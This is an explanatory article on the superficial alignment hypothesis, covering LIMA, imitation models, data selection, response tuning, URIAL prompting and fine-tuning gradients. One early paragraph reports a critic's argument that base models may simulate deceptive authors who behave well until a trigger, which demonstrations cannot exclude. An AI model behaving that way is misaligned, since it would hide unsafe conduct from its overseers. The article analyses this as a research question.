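A post on the forum LessWrong, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, called the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading". One of its complaints is that the headline figures combine wins with ties. The table below separates them. The last column gives the post's estimate of how often LIMA would win if judges had to choose, assuming that preferences are normally distributed and that judges declare a tie when the difference is small.

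| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither much better | Rival preferred | Estimated LIMA wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

LIMA beat two weaker models and lost to three stronger ones, with clear losses to GPT-4 and Claude. Even so, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples produced an assistant roughly comparable to DaVinci003, whose developers had used much more human feedback.

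The post's second complaint is that Zhou and colleagues relied on preference judgments and reported no standard benchmarks of knowledge, coding or truthfulness. The researchers also wrote most of the safety prompts themselves and tried them only on LIMA, so there was no baseline for judging whether 80% was good or bad. One commenter defended the use of human judges because benchmark questions may have leaked into training data and some benchmarks are poorly designed. They added that GPT-4 was then the best model available, which made it a very demanding comparison. Another commenter noted that MMLU, a set of exam questions, measures capabilities that alignment training rarely improves.

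The critic also made a theoretical argument, under the heading *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*. A base model predicts text as if any of many possible authors might be writing, including deceptive ones who behave well until some trigger appears. Those deceptive authors could also have written a small set of good answers, so training on it cannot rule them out. A commenter objected that eliminating harmful responses was never part of the hypothesis. The critic replied that the argument was aimed at the corollary, but conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not defined "sufficiently" and might be satisfied with safe responses 80% of the time. The argument applies to datasets of any size, since a deceptive author could have written a million good answers too. It is an objection to treating demonstrations as a guarantee of safety, and it doesn't address how well 1,000 of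 them teach a model to answer requests.

### Copying style without copying facts

The lack of benchmarks mattered because people who judge answers by preference may reward style and miss errors. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found this problem in models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

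Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More training data barely changed the ratings, but the outputs looked increasingly like ChatGPT's. The last column of the table below compares two ChatGPT responses to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure of style | LLaMA before fine-tuning | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT response |
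|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation of length with ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models did not become more factually accurate. After training on the broad set of conversations, the 7-billion-weight model's score on Natural Questions fell from 17 to 10, and the 13-billion-weight model's fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitation model used the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

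Training on narrower data worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Fine-tuning on these raised the smaller model's score to 22 and the larger one's to 27. Both this gain and the earlier losses may partly reflect format. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, and a model trained on long conversations may put the right answer inside a paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational style conflicted with the benchmarks.

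These results support the first half of the superficial alignment hypothesis more directly than LIMA does. Fine-tuning on tens of millions of tokens changed tone and layout almost completely but did not add general knowledge, whereas using a larger base model improved the benchmark scores. The results also weaken LIMA's own evidence, because its crowd workers could have missed factual errors for the same reason.

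### Scoring examples for quality and difficulty

LIMA's researchers selected their data with simple rules and a lot of reading. Later work tries to automate the choice. One widely used score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), compares how well a model predicts a response *y* with and without its instruction *x*:

$$\text{IFD}(y\mid x)=\frac{\text{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

PPL stands for perplexity. If a response has a perplexity of 8 without the instruction and 4 with it, its IFD is 0.5. A value near 1 means the instruction hardly helps the model predict the response, and selection methods treat such examples as difficult and therefore informative.

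Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, propose a measure based on in-context learning. They put a candidate example *a* in the prompt as a demonstration and measure how much it lowers the difficulty of a related example *b*:

$$\text{ICI}_{a\to b}=\text{IFD}(y_b\mid x_b)-\text{IFD}(y_b\mid a,x_b)$$

To choose the related examples, they find a candidate's nearest neighbours in meaning, sort them into clusters and take the most complex instruction from each. They then average the reductions, giving more weight to examples further from the candidate, so that the candidate gets little credit for helping with a near-copy of itself. Finally, they pick the highest-scoring candidates, skipping any that resemble one already chosen.

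They tested this by selecting 10% of two public instruction datasets. An AI judge compared each resulting model with one trained on the full dataset. A score of 1 means a draw, and 1.2 means that wins exceeded losses by 20% of the prompts. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| How the 10% was chosen | Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|
| High IFD | 1.198 | 1.186 |
| DEITA: AI grades for complexity and quality, plus variety | 1.076 | 1.114 |
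| NUGGETS: value as a demonstration on a fixed set of tasks | 1.133 | 1.133 |
| SelectIT: the model's own uncertainty when rating examples | 1.146 | 1.176 |
| Han and Huang's method | 1.215 | 1.169 |

Training on each subset worked better than training on the full dataset, which fits LIMA's finding that more examples don't necessarily help. Mathematics was a partial exception. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model trained on all of WizardLM scored 55.4%, while the model trained on Han and Huang's selection scored 52.8%.

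Difficulty was a poor guide to an example's value as a demonstration. The hardest 10% of examples and the most helpful 10% overlapped by only 10.1% in one dataset and 14.4% in the other, where chance alone would give 10%. Han and Huang describe the relationship as negative in their abstract, but they report positive rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.26 for the full lists. Difficulty and helpfulness seem weakly related overall and almost unrelated among the top-ranked examples.

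### Does careful selection beat a random sample?

Han and Huang's main comparisons don't include a random 10% sample, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from choosing good examples and how much from training on less data. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared selection methods with random sampling, using each to pick 10,000 examples from large, varied datasets. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, no selection method consistently beat random sampling by more than 1%, and some did worse than the worst of five random samples.

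Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) offer an explanation in *Rethinking Data Selection*: a random sample resembles the whole dataset, whereas the hardest examples come from a few parts of it. To measure this coverage, they clustered the examples by the model's internal representations, then calculated how far each subset's mix of clusters diverged from that of the full dataset. Across two models and three question-answering datasets, subsets that diverged more gave lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They caution that this does not establish cause and effect.

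They also built a selection method based only on coverage. It groups the data into as many clusters as the number of examples wanted, then picks one example at random from each. They tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of many subjects and tasks, with OLMo 2 7B as the base model. BBH tests difficult reasoning and HumanEval tests programming.

| How the subset was chosen | BBH, 500 examples | BBH, 2,500 examples | HumanEval, 500 examples | HumanEval, 2,500 examples |
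|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 11.5% | 47.2% | 6.5% | 30.3% |
| Most variable during training | 7.5% | 49.7% | 14.9% | 31.5% |
| Random | 47.4% | 48.8% | 30.8% | 36.5% |
| Coverage | 48.6% | 48.8% | 30.5% | 31.8% |

Training on all 50,000 examples gave 48.5% on BBH and 45.9% on HumanEval. With 500 examples, the choice mattered a lot, mostly because two of the difficulty scores produced very bad subsets. With 2,500, selecting for coverage was no better than random sampling on BBH and worse on HumanEval. On MMLU, coverage gave 62.6%, random sampling 61.2% and the full set 62.2%. Programming scores kept improving with more data, and no subset of up to 12,500 examples matched the full set.

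Other comparisons suggest that selection helps mainly when few examples are used or the data is noisy. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) selected examples for particular target tasks and found that random selection often did worse with few examples but could compete with more. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), random subsets containing 1% to 15% of Alpaca always produced worse models than the full dataset, while subsets chosen with the paper's own score produced better ones. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports gains of about 1% to 3% over the best rival method with 10,000 examples, and its largest gains over training on the full dataset came from noisier data. However, it started from models that were already instruction-tuned, so its results are weak evidence about turning a base model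 into an assistant.

### Choosing responses that fit the model

A developer can also keep the instructions fixed and choose among possible responses. The obvious choice would be the answer from the strongest available model. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, found that it was often better to choose the answer the base model already considered most likely. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each instruction and has the base model score them. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) describes this score as the average log-probability per token. With *R*(*x*) for the responses collected for instruction *x*, and θ₀ for the weights before fine-tuning, the chosen response is

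$$y^*=\arg\max_{y\in R(x)}\frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$$

Selecting responses close to the base model's distribution needs only one pass of the model over each candidate, with no gradients. The rationale is that these responses require less change to the model, so training on them puts less of what it learned in pretraining at risk.

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues used about 80,800 instructions in programming, mathematics and logic. Six models generated around ten extra responses per instruction, and the researchers discarded those with wrong final answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 on the benchmarks when trained on GRAPE's choices, 38.8 when trained on responses from the strongest model (Llama 3.1 405B), and 31.7 when trained on three times as many responses chosen at random. GRAPE also did best on the three other base models, and its lead over the strongest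 model's responses reached 13.8 points on Qwen2.5 7B.

The second experiment used existing responses to 350,400 instructions from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 datasets. With the same instructions each time, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 when trained on the most probable responses, 32.8 on random ones and 30.8 on the least probable. Training on all the available data, 4.5 times as much, gave an average of 33.2. The choice of response hardly affected MMLU scores (64.5% with the most probable responses and 63.2% with the least probable), but it changed scores on a set of competition mathematics problems by about nine percentage points.

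Fine-tuning can work less well when the responses fit the base model too closely. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on answers generated by an already fine-tuned version of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4, compared with 36.8 on the original dataset. They attribute the drop to less variety in the answers. The best data in these experiments came from other models but used wording and reasoning that were already likely under the base model.

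*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) finds that whether likely or unlikely responses teach reasoning better depends on the model's capacity and how long it trains. *The Signal is in the Steps* argues for scoring long chains of reasoning step by step instead of averaging over the whole response.

Recent experiments confirm that a stronger model is not necessarily a better teacher. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the researchers trained a separate student on each of several models' answers to the same prompts. The students scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on a test of learning from material in the prompt. The strongest teacher, which scored 27.0, produced the weakest student. That student learned to keep its reasoning short, as its teacher did, but did not match its teacher's performance.

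Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* that fitting a model closely to its fine-tuning examples can weaken its other abilities. They trained Qwen3-32B, which already reasons before answering, to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as which language to use. Fine-tuning on complete GPT-5 responses raised compliance from 13% to 92% but lowered accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 61% to 43%. Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning, with small corrections where it broke the instruction, kept mathematics accuracy at 61% but raised compliance to only 40%. They then trained on the same corrected texts but applied the imitation loss only to the corrections, which averaged fewer than two tokens each, and used a KL penalty to keep predictions on the remaining text close to the original model's. This raised compliance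 to 87% and lowered mathematics accuracy only to 57%.

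## What does the base model already know about answering instructions?

An instruction-response pair shows a model both what a good response looks like and which response belongs to which instruction. If a base model has already learned from web text how to match answers to questions, fine-tuning only has to teach it what a good response looks like. That would help explain why a thousand pairs can be enough.

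### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues tested this by deleting the instructions. They took LIMA's examples, left the user's turn in the chat template empty, and fine-tuned on the responses. With ∅ for the empty instruction, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid\varnothing)$$

Response tuning fine-tunes a model on responses without their instructions, so the model cannot learn from the data that a question about kickball calls for an answer about kickball. At test time, the instruction goes back into its usual place in the template.

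The comparison model was again fine-tuned on the full pairs. The win rates correct for the AI judge's preference for longer answers, and 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

| Base model | Win rate without fine-tuning | Win rate after response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 4.7% | 43.7% |

Training on the full pairs works better, but most of the improvement comes without the instructions.

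The responses might still have leaked some information about the instructions, because a response can begin by restating the question. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify such responses in LIMA and rewrite them without the restatement; it found 99 among 1,030. OLMo's win rate after response tuning was then 43.3%, almost the same as before. Using meaningless labels in the template lowered Llama's win rate only to 41.8%.

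An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently ran a similar experiment. They trained four newer base models on the responses from three datasets, including LIMA and Alpaca, and asked people whether the models' answers were acceptable. On average across the datasets, evaluators accepted 90% of answers from the response-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights and 84% from the 2-billion-weight version. The newer models' pretraining may have included more instruction data, which would make the result less surprising.

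Training on instruction-response pairs instead of responses alone mainly helped with exact requirements. On InFoBench, a test that splits each instruction into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of them after training on Alpaca's pairs and 69% after training on the responses alone. One instruction was to write exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The model trained on responses alone wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

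An and colleagues also added between 100 and 500 refusals to sets of 1,000 responses, without the harmful requests that had prompted the refusals. The resulting models refused far more harmful requests than models trained without refusals, and were not much more likely to refuse harmless ones. Their refusal rates for harmful requests approached those of models trained on the pairs, though they needed more examples. The refusals explained which safety rule applied, so the training text still described the kinds of request to refuse, but the model had to recognise such requests without having seen any in fine-tuning.

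### Ranking answers without producing them

If base models can already match answers to instructions, it should be possible to see this before any fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues took two unrelated instruction-response pairs, (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′), and checked whether the model gave the right response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)>p_\theta(y'\mid x)$$

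They call this the response ranking capability. A model that ignored the instruction would pass half the time. These are the rates on pairs from the Alpaca dataset:

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning on LIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Instruction tuning did not improve the ranking in either model. The rates may understate how well the models match answers to instructions, because the test compares the probabilities of whole responses. Each additional token lowers a response's probability, so a long correct answer can score lower than a short irrelevant one.

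A model can rank answers correctly and still rarely write one, because the test only compares answers with each other. In the invented corpus, answers follow only 2% of bare requests. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a model assigns nearly all of that 2% probability to tiramisu recipes and one part in a million to explanations of chess. It ranks the recipe far above the chess explanation but will usually write another request.

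Multiplying the odds of every answer by 931, the factor that raised the share of answers to 95%, makes the recipe the usual continuation, while the chess explanation rises only to about 1 in 21,000. The factor is the same whatever the request is about, so the recipe is the more likely answer because the base model already gave it a higher probability.

Bayes' rule expresses the same idea:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

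The factor *p*(*y*) is how probable a text is as a response before the model sees the instruction, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is how well the instruction fits that response. Response tuning trains only *p*(*y*) directly. This training could still damage *p*(*x* | *y*), since both factors depend on the same weights, but the good results of response tuning suggest that it mostly stays intact.

### Training on a single kind of task

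On this account, a model trained on unsuitable responses should give unsuitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the same two base models on datasets that each covered a single task, and compared the resulting models with models trained on LIMA.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
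| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems with given titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes for named dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained on four of the five datasets answered general requests. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems replied in prose with an account of geographical features and early settlers. The model trained on recipes began its answer with a hyphen, as all its training recipes did, and then listed the origins of several names. Similarly, the model trained on mathematics ended many of its answers on other subjects with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how its dataset marks a final result. When questions closely resembled the training problems, its entire answers followed the dataset's style.

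The narrow datasets may work because each example still pairs a request with something that fulfils it, such as a poem that fits its title or a program that does what the user asked. Training on these pairs could make the model more likely to respond to the text before the marker, even if it learns little about what a good biography looks like. The narrow datasets' win rates are well below the 43% for response tuning, so the kind of response in the training data does matter.

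Chess was the exception, as the models trained on it answered almost every instruction with a game of chess. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because chess openings are so predictable. Most games begin with one of a few moves, so training can push nearly all the probability onto those moves regardless of the prompt. After the first move, the most likely continuation is the rest of a game. The prompts were also unlike requests in ordinary language, since each consisted only of the two players' ratings.

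### Three hand-written rules

So many kinds of fine-tuning produced instruction following that Hewitt and colleagues suspected the necessary change was simple. To test this, they left the weights of Llama-2-7B alone and wrote a small program that adjusts its predictions. For each possible next token *w*, after the text *x* so far, they multiplied the base model's probability by one from their rules:

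$$p_a(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The rules assign each token a score, and a score of *s* multiplies the token's weight by *e*<sup>*s*</sup>. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of these products over the vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The last column gives the win rate when the other two rules remain.

| Rule | Score | Win rate without this rule |
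|---|---|---|
| Make the end token more likely as the response gets longer | 15 × length ÷ 250 | 10.4% |
| Adjust 15 fixed tokens by the same amounts at every step | From −6 to +1 | 16.3% |
| Make tokens already in the response less likely | −1.5 | 14.3% |

With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons against the LIMA-tuned version, up from 2.4%. That is about as good as the best result from training Llama on a single task.

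The first rule multiplies the weight of the end token by about 400 after 100 tokens. The second lowers the scores of eight tokens, including parts of the template's markers, which base models tend to repeat, and the words "I", "We" and "should", which they used when wrongly refusing to answer. It lowers the score of "I" by 5, which divides the word's weight by about 150. It also raises the scores of seven other tokens, such as bullet points, heading marks and the exclamation mark, by 1.

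The rules depend only on the response so far, not on the instruction, so anything in an answer that fits the question must come from the base model. This is stronger evidence than response tuning gives, because training on responses changes billions of weights and could have effects that are hard to trace.

However, the experiment covers only one base model, and Hewitt and colleagues tuned the rules by hand on 56 separate validation instructions. They print three sample answers and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. The rules are enough for basic instruction following, but the answers are much worse than those of a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples.

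### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how tuned models differ from their base models. They had the tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At every position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and looked up where it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. They call a position unshifted if the base model ranks that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

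Over 1,000 questions, the token chosen by the chat version of Llama-2-7B was also the base model's most likely token at an average of 77.7% of positions, and was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's token fell outside the base model's top three at only about 5% to 8% of positions. The chat version of Llama had also been through reinforcement learning, but the other two pairs, whose tuned models had only supervised fine-tuning, gave similar results.

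The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety. They included "Thank" and "Here" at the start of answers, "However" and "Remember" as links between sentences, and "sorry" and "cannot" in refusals. In an answer about a small breed of dog, the word "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were unshifted. The two models differed most near the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice ranked better than fifth on average among the base model's predictions, and the KL divergence between the two models fell as the answer went on.

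These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, but they don't mean that the base model could have written 77.7% of the answer on its own, because at each position it saw the tuned model's earlier words. An opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" already steers the base model towards an answer. In a 200-token answer, the base model's first choice would still differ from the tuned model's at about 45 positions (22.3%), and a change in the first few words can affect everything after them.

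### Does a small number of changes mean a simple change?

Hewitt and colleagues object that a sparse difference need not be a simple one. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but finding the other 5% of positions, and the right moves for them, could still require most of the strong program's skill. Their three rules address this objection because the rules themselves are simple.

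For instruction following, the positions where a tuned model disagrees with its base model are fairly easy to find. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) observed in *Nudging* that the base model is unsure at these positions. When the base Llama-2-70B solved school mathematics problems, its top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the tuned model disagreed.

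Fei and colleagues used this to combine two models. A large base model writes the answer, and whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, a small tuned model supplies the next word. The small model contributes about 10% of the tokens. These are the average scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge:

| Model family | Large base model | Small tuned model | The two combined | Large tuned model |
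|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

One test asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. The large Gemma base model got 6.7% right and the small tuned model 4.7%, but together they got 86.0%. The large model evidently could do the task, and the small one started it on a response that let it do so. But choosing the right words is harder than finding where they go. The small tuned model that supplies them still has billions of weights in two of the three families, so this experiment doesn't show that a few rules would be enough to choose them.

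The chess comparison fits reinforcement learning better. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team studied models trained with rewards for correct final answers. Training left Qwen2.5-32B's predictions almost unchanged at 83% to 98% of positions, depending on the method. The team then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. For one version of the training, replacing about 38 tokens per solution (3.9%) raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model.

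Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's token choices into the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down to 8%. A few token changes accounted for the whole gain in accuracy. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader, so a person could not easily have written rules for choosing between them.

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to both kinds of training, using reasoning problems they built from programming contests.

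| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the shifted tokens included words from the phrasing of the problems, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". After reinforcement learning, they were more often words for steps in a calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "determined". The figure of 78.9% is not directly comparable to the 77.7% from 2023, because the newer experiment used long solutions to reasoning problems and its starting models, such as Qwen3-8B, had already been through post-training. The newer experiment does show that supervised fine-tuning can change predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning does. *Sparse but Critical* reports the same contrast for Qwen2.5-32B.

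### Getting answers with a prompt

If tuned models differ from base models mainly in style, a few examples of that style in the prompt might be enough to make a base model answer like a tuned one. Lin and colleagues tested this by putting the same prompt, called URIAL, before every user's question. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and contains general instructions for an assistant and three questions with carefully written answers. A typical answer restates the question in a friendly way, gives a detailed numbered list and finishes with a short summary. One question is about how to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer is a refusal that includes sympathy and other suggestions.

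Lin and colleagues had OpenAI models grade the answers to 1,000 test instructions on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Template only | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

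The style of the examples mattered, as Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 when given ordinary examples with short, plain answers. Some of URIAL's lead may therefore come from graders rewarding friendly lists, a format favoured by two of the six criteria, engagement and depth. Lin and colleagues note that fine-tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

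Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10 and includes a follow-up to every question. They compared each model prompted with URIAL to its official tuned version.

| Base model | First question, URIAL | First question, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
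|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched fine-tuning on the first question for the two older models, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, but not for the others. It did worse on every follow-up, probably because its examples contain only one exchange each. Adding a second exchange to each example raised the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44.

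Some of the performance credited to the prompt also comes from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and applied a penalty for repeating tokens, which has much the same effect as Hewitt and colleagues' third rule. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first question, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The score of 6.61 is surprisingly high, since Shi and colleagues measured only 1.16 for the base version of Llama-2-7B on the same benchmark. Differences in the models, prompt format and token selection could all contribute to the gap, so a single score for "the base model" means little without these details.

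### Do the examples need matching questions?

The prompting counterpart of response tuning is to give the model example answers without their questions. Zhao and colleagues tried this and several other changes to the examples. The results below are first-question MT-Bench scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The longer prompt adds three examples that a search selected for raising the MT-Bench score.

| Content of the prompt | Three examples | Six examples |
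|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Answers next to the wrong questions | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |

With three examples, answers alone worked almost as well as full question-and-answer pairs. An and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the questions from URIAL, including on harmful requests. The model did worse with questions alone than with no examples, which fits the idea that a base model tends to continue a list of questions with more questions.

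In the mismatched pairs, the answers are unrelated to the questions before them, and with six such examples in the prompt the model apparently follows that pattern. Context can therefore override the model's ability to match answers to questions. The full pairs clearly do better with six examples, although the search selected the additional examples as pairs, which probably favours the full pairs.

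### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Official tuned models were trained on far more than URIAL's three examples, so comparing them with URIAL doesn't show whether prompting or fine-tuning makes better use of the same data. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested both methods on the same examples from a high-quality synthetic dataset. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave nearly identical first-question scores with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt.

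The benefit of adding examples to the prompt levelled off after 10 to 30, while the fine-tuned Mistral model kept improving as its dataset grew to 4,000 examples. The difference was greatest on follow-up questions. Although every example contained a single exchange, fine-tuning on more of them improved the follow-up answers, while putting more of them in the prompt made those answers worse than the base model's. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the prompted model copies the style of the examples too closely to adapt to a longer conversation.

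Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, asked whether instruction tuning lets a model solve kinds of task that its base version cannot. They fine-tuned 90 models, based on Llama 2 and Mistral, using instructions for up to 37 language tasks. They then compared the tuned models, prompted without examples, with base models prompted with a few solved examples of each task. Some of the tasks were not in the fine-tuning data.

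Tuned models have seen much more task data than base models, which makes a direct comparison of scores unfair, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for a correlation instead. The scores were significantly correlated. Tuned models tended to do well on the tasks that base models could do from examples, though the tasks in the fine-tuning data also influenced their scores. The researchers conclude that pretraining limits what a tuned model can solve, just as it limits the base model.

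A correlation is weaker evidence than equal scores would be. Some tasks are harder than others for almost any model, so even two unrelated models' scores would probably correlate somewhat. The scores would also still correlate if instruction tuning raised performance on every task while keeping the tasks in the same order. The study supports the view that tuned models build on abilities already present in the base model, but it cannot rule out that fine-tuning adds some abilities of its own.

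## Why can a few gradient steps change behaviour so widely?

After only a few hundred gradient steps, LIMA could answer requests on subjects and in formats that its training examples did not include. This is partly because the gradient is largest where the curated text differs from the base model's predictions, and the weights it changes also affect predictions for many other prompts.

### The training signal at the output

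The last layer of a language model gives every token *i* in the vocabulary a score *z*<sub>i</sub>, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, written π here:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the next token in the training text is *k*, the loss is

$$L=-\log\pi_k=-z_k+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Raising *z*<sub>i</sub> slightly changes the second term at the rate π<sub>i</sub>. It changes the first term only if *i* is the correct token, at the rate −1. The gradient is therefore

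$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i-\mathbf{1}[i=k]$$

Averaged over many occurrences of the same context, this becomes π<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>, where *p*<sub>i</sub> is how often token *i* actually comes next in the training text. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it changes each score in proportion to *p*<sub>i</sub> − π<sub>i</sub>.

By the end of pretraining, π is close to *p* on web text and the average push is close to zero. Switching to curated text changes *p*. In the invented corpus, a bare request was followed by further requests 60% of the time, other page text 38% of the time and an answer 2% of the time. If these were three single tokens and the curated text always continued with an answer, the first step would push the answer's score up by 0.98 units and push the scores for further requests and other page text down by 0.60 and 0.38.

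The push toward the correct token equals one minus the probability the model already gives it. Inside an answer, a base model might already give the correct token a probability of 0.95, so the push is only 0.05. Most of the signal therefore comes from where curated text differs from web text, such as the first words of a response and the point where it stops. The push also shrinks as the model learns. When the model answers half the time, the push has fallen to 0.5, and when it answers 95% of the time, the push is 0.05.

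### How one example affects other prompts

Training cannot change the scores for one prompt alone, because it changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. The simplest case is a network whose last layer, a matrix *W*, reads from fixed features φ(*x*), the quantities that the earlier layers compute from the text. The scores are then *z*(*x*) = *W*φ(*x*). One gradient step on a training prompt *x*<sub>u</sub>, with learning rate η, changes the scores for any other prompt *x*<sub>o</sub> by

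$$\Delta z(x_o)=\eta\,\big(\phi(x_o)\cdot\phi(x_u)\big)\,\big(p(x_u)-\pi(x_u)\big)$$

The last factor is the push from the training prompt, and the dot product measures how many features the two prompts share.

Suppose every prompt activates two features, each with strength 1. One marks the end of a request and is common to all prompts, and the other represents the prompt's topic. A gradient step on a request for tiramisu then moves the scores for a physics question half as far as those for the tiramisu request, because the physics question shares only one of the two features. Count each shared feature as one unit of push per step. After one step on each of 1,000 prompts with different topics, including tiramisu, all with the same push towards answering, the tiramisu request has received 1,001 units, compared with 1,000 for a request on a topic that never appeared in the data.

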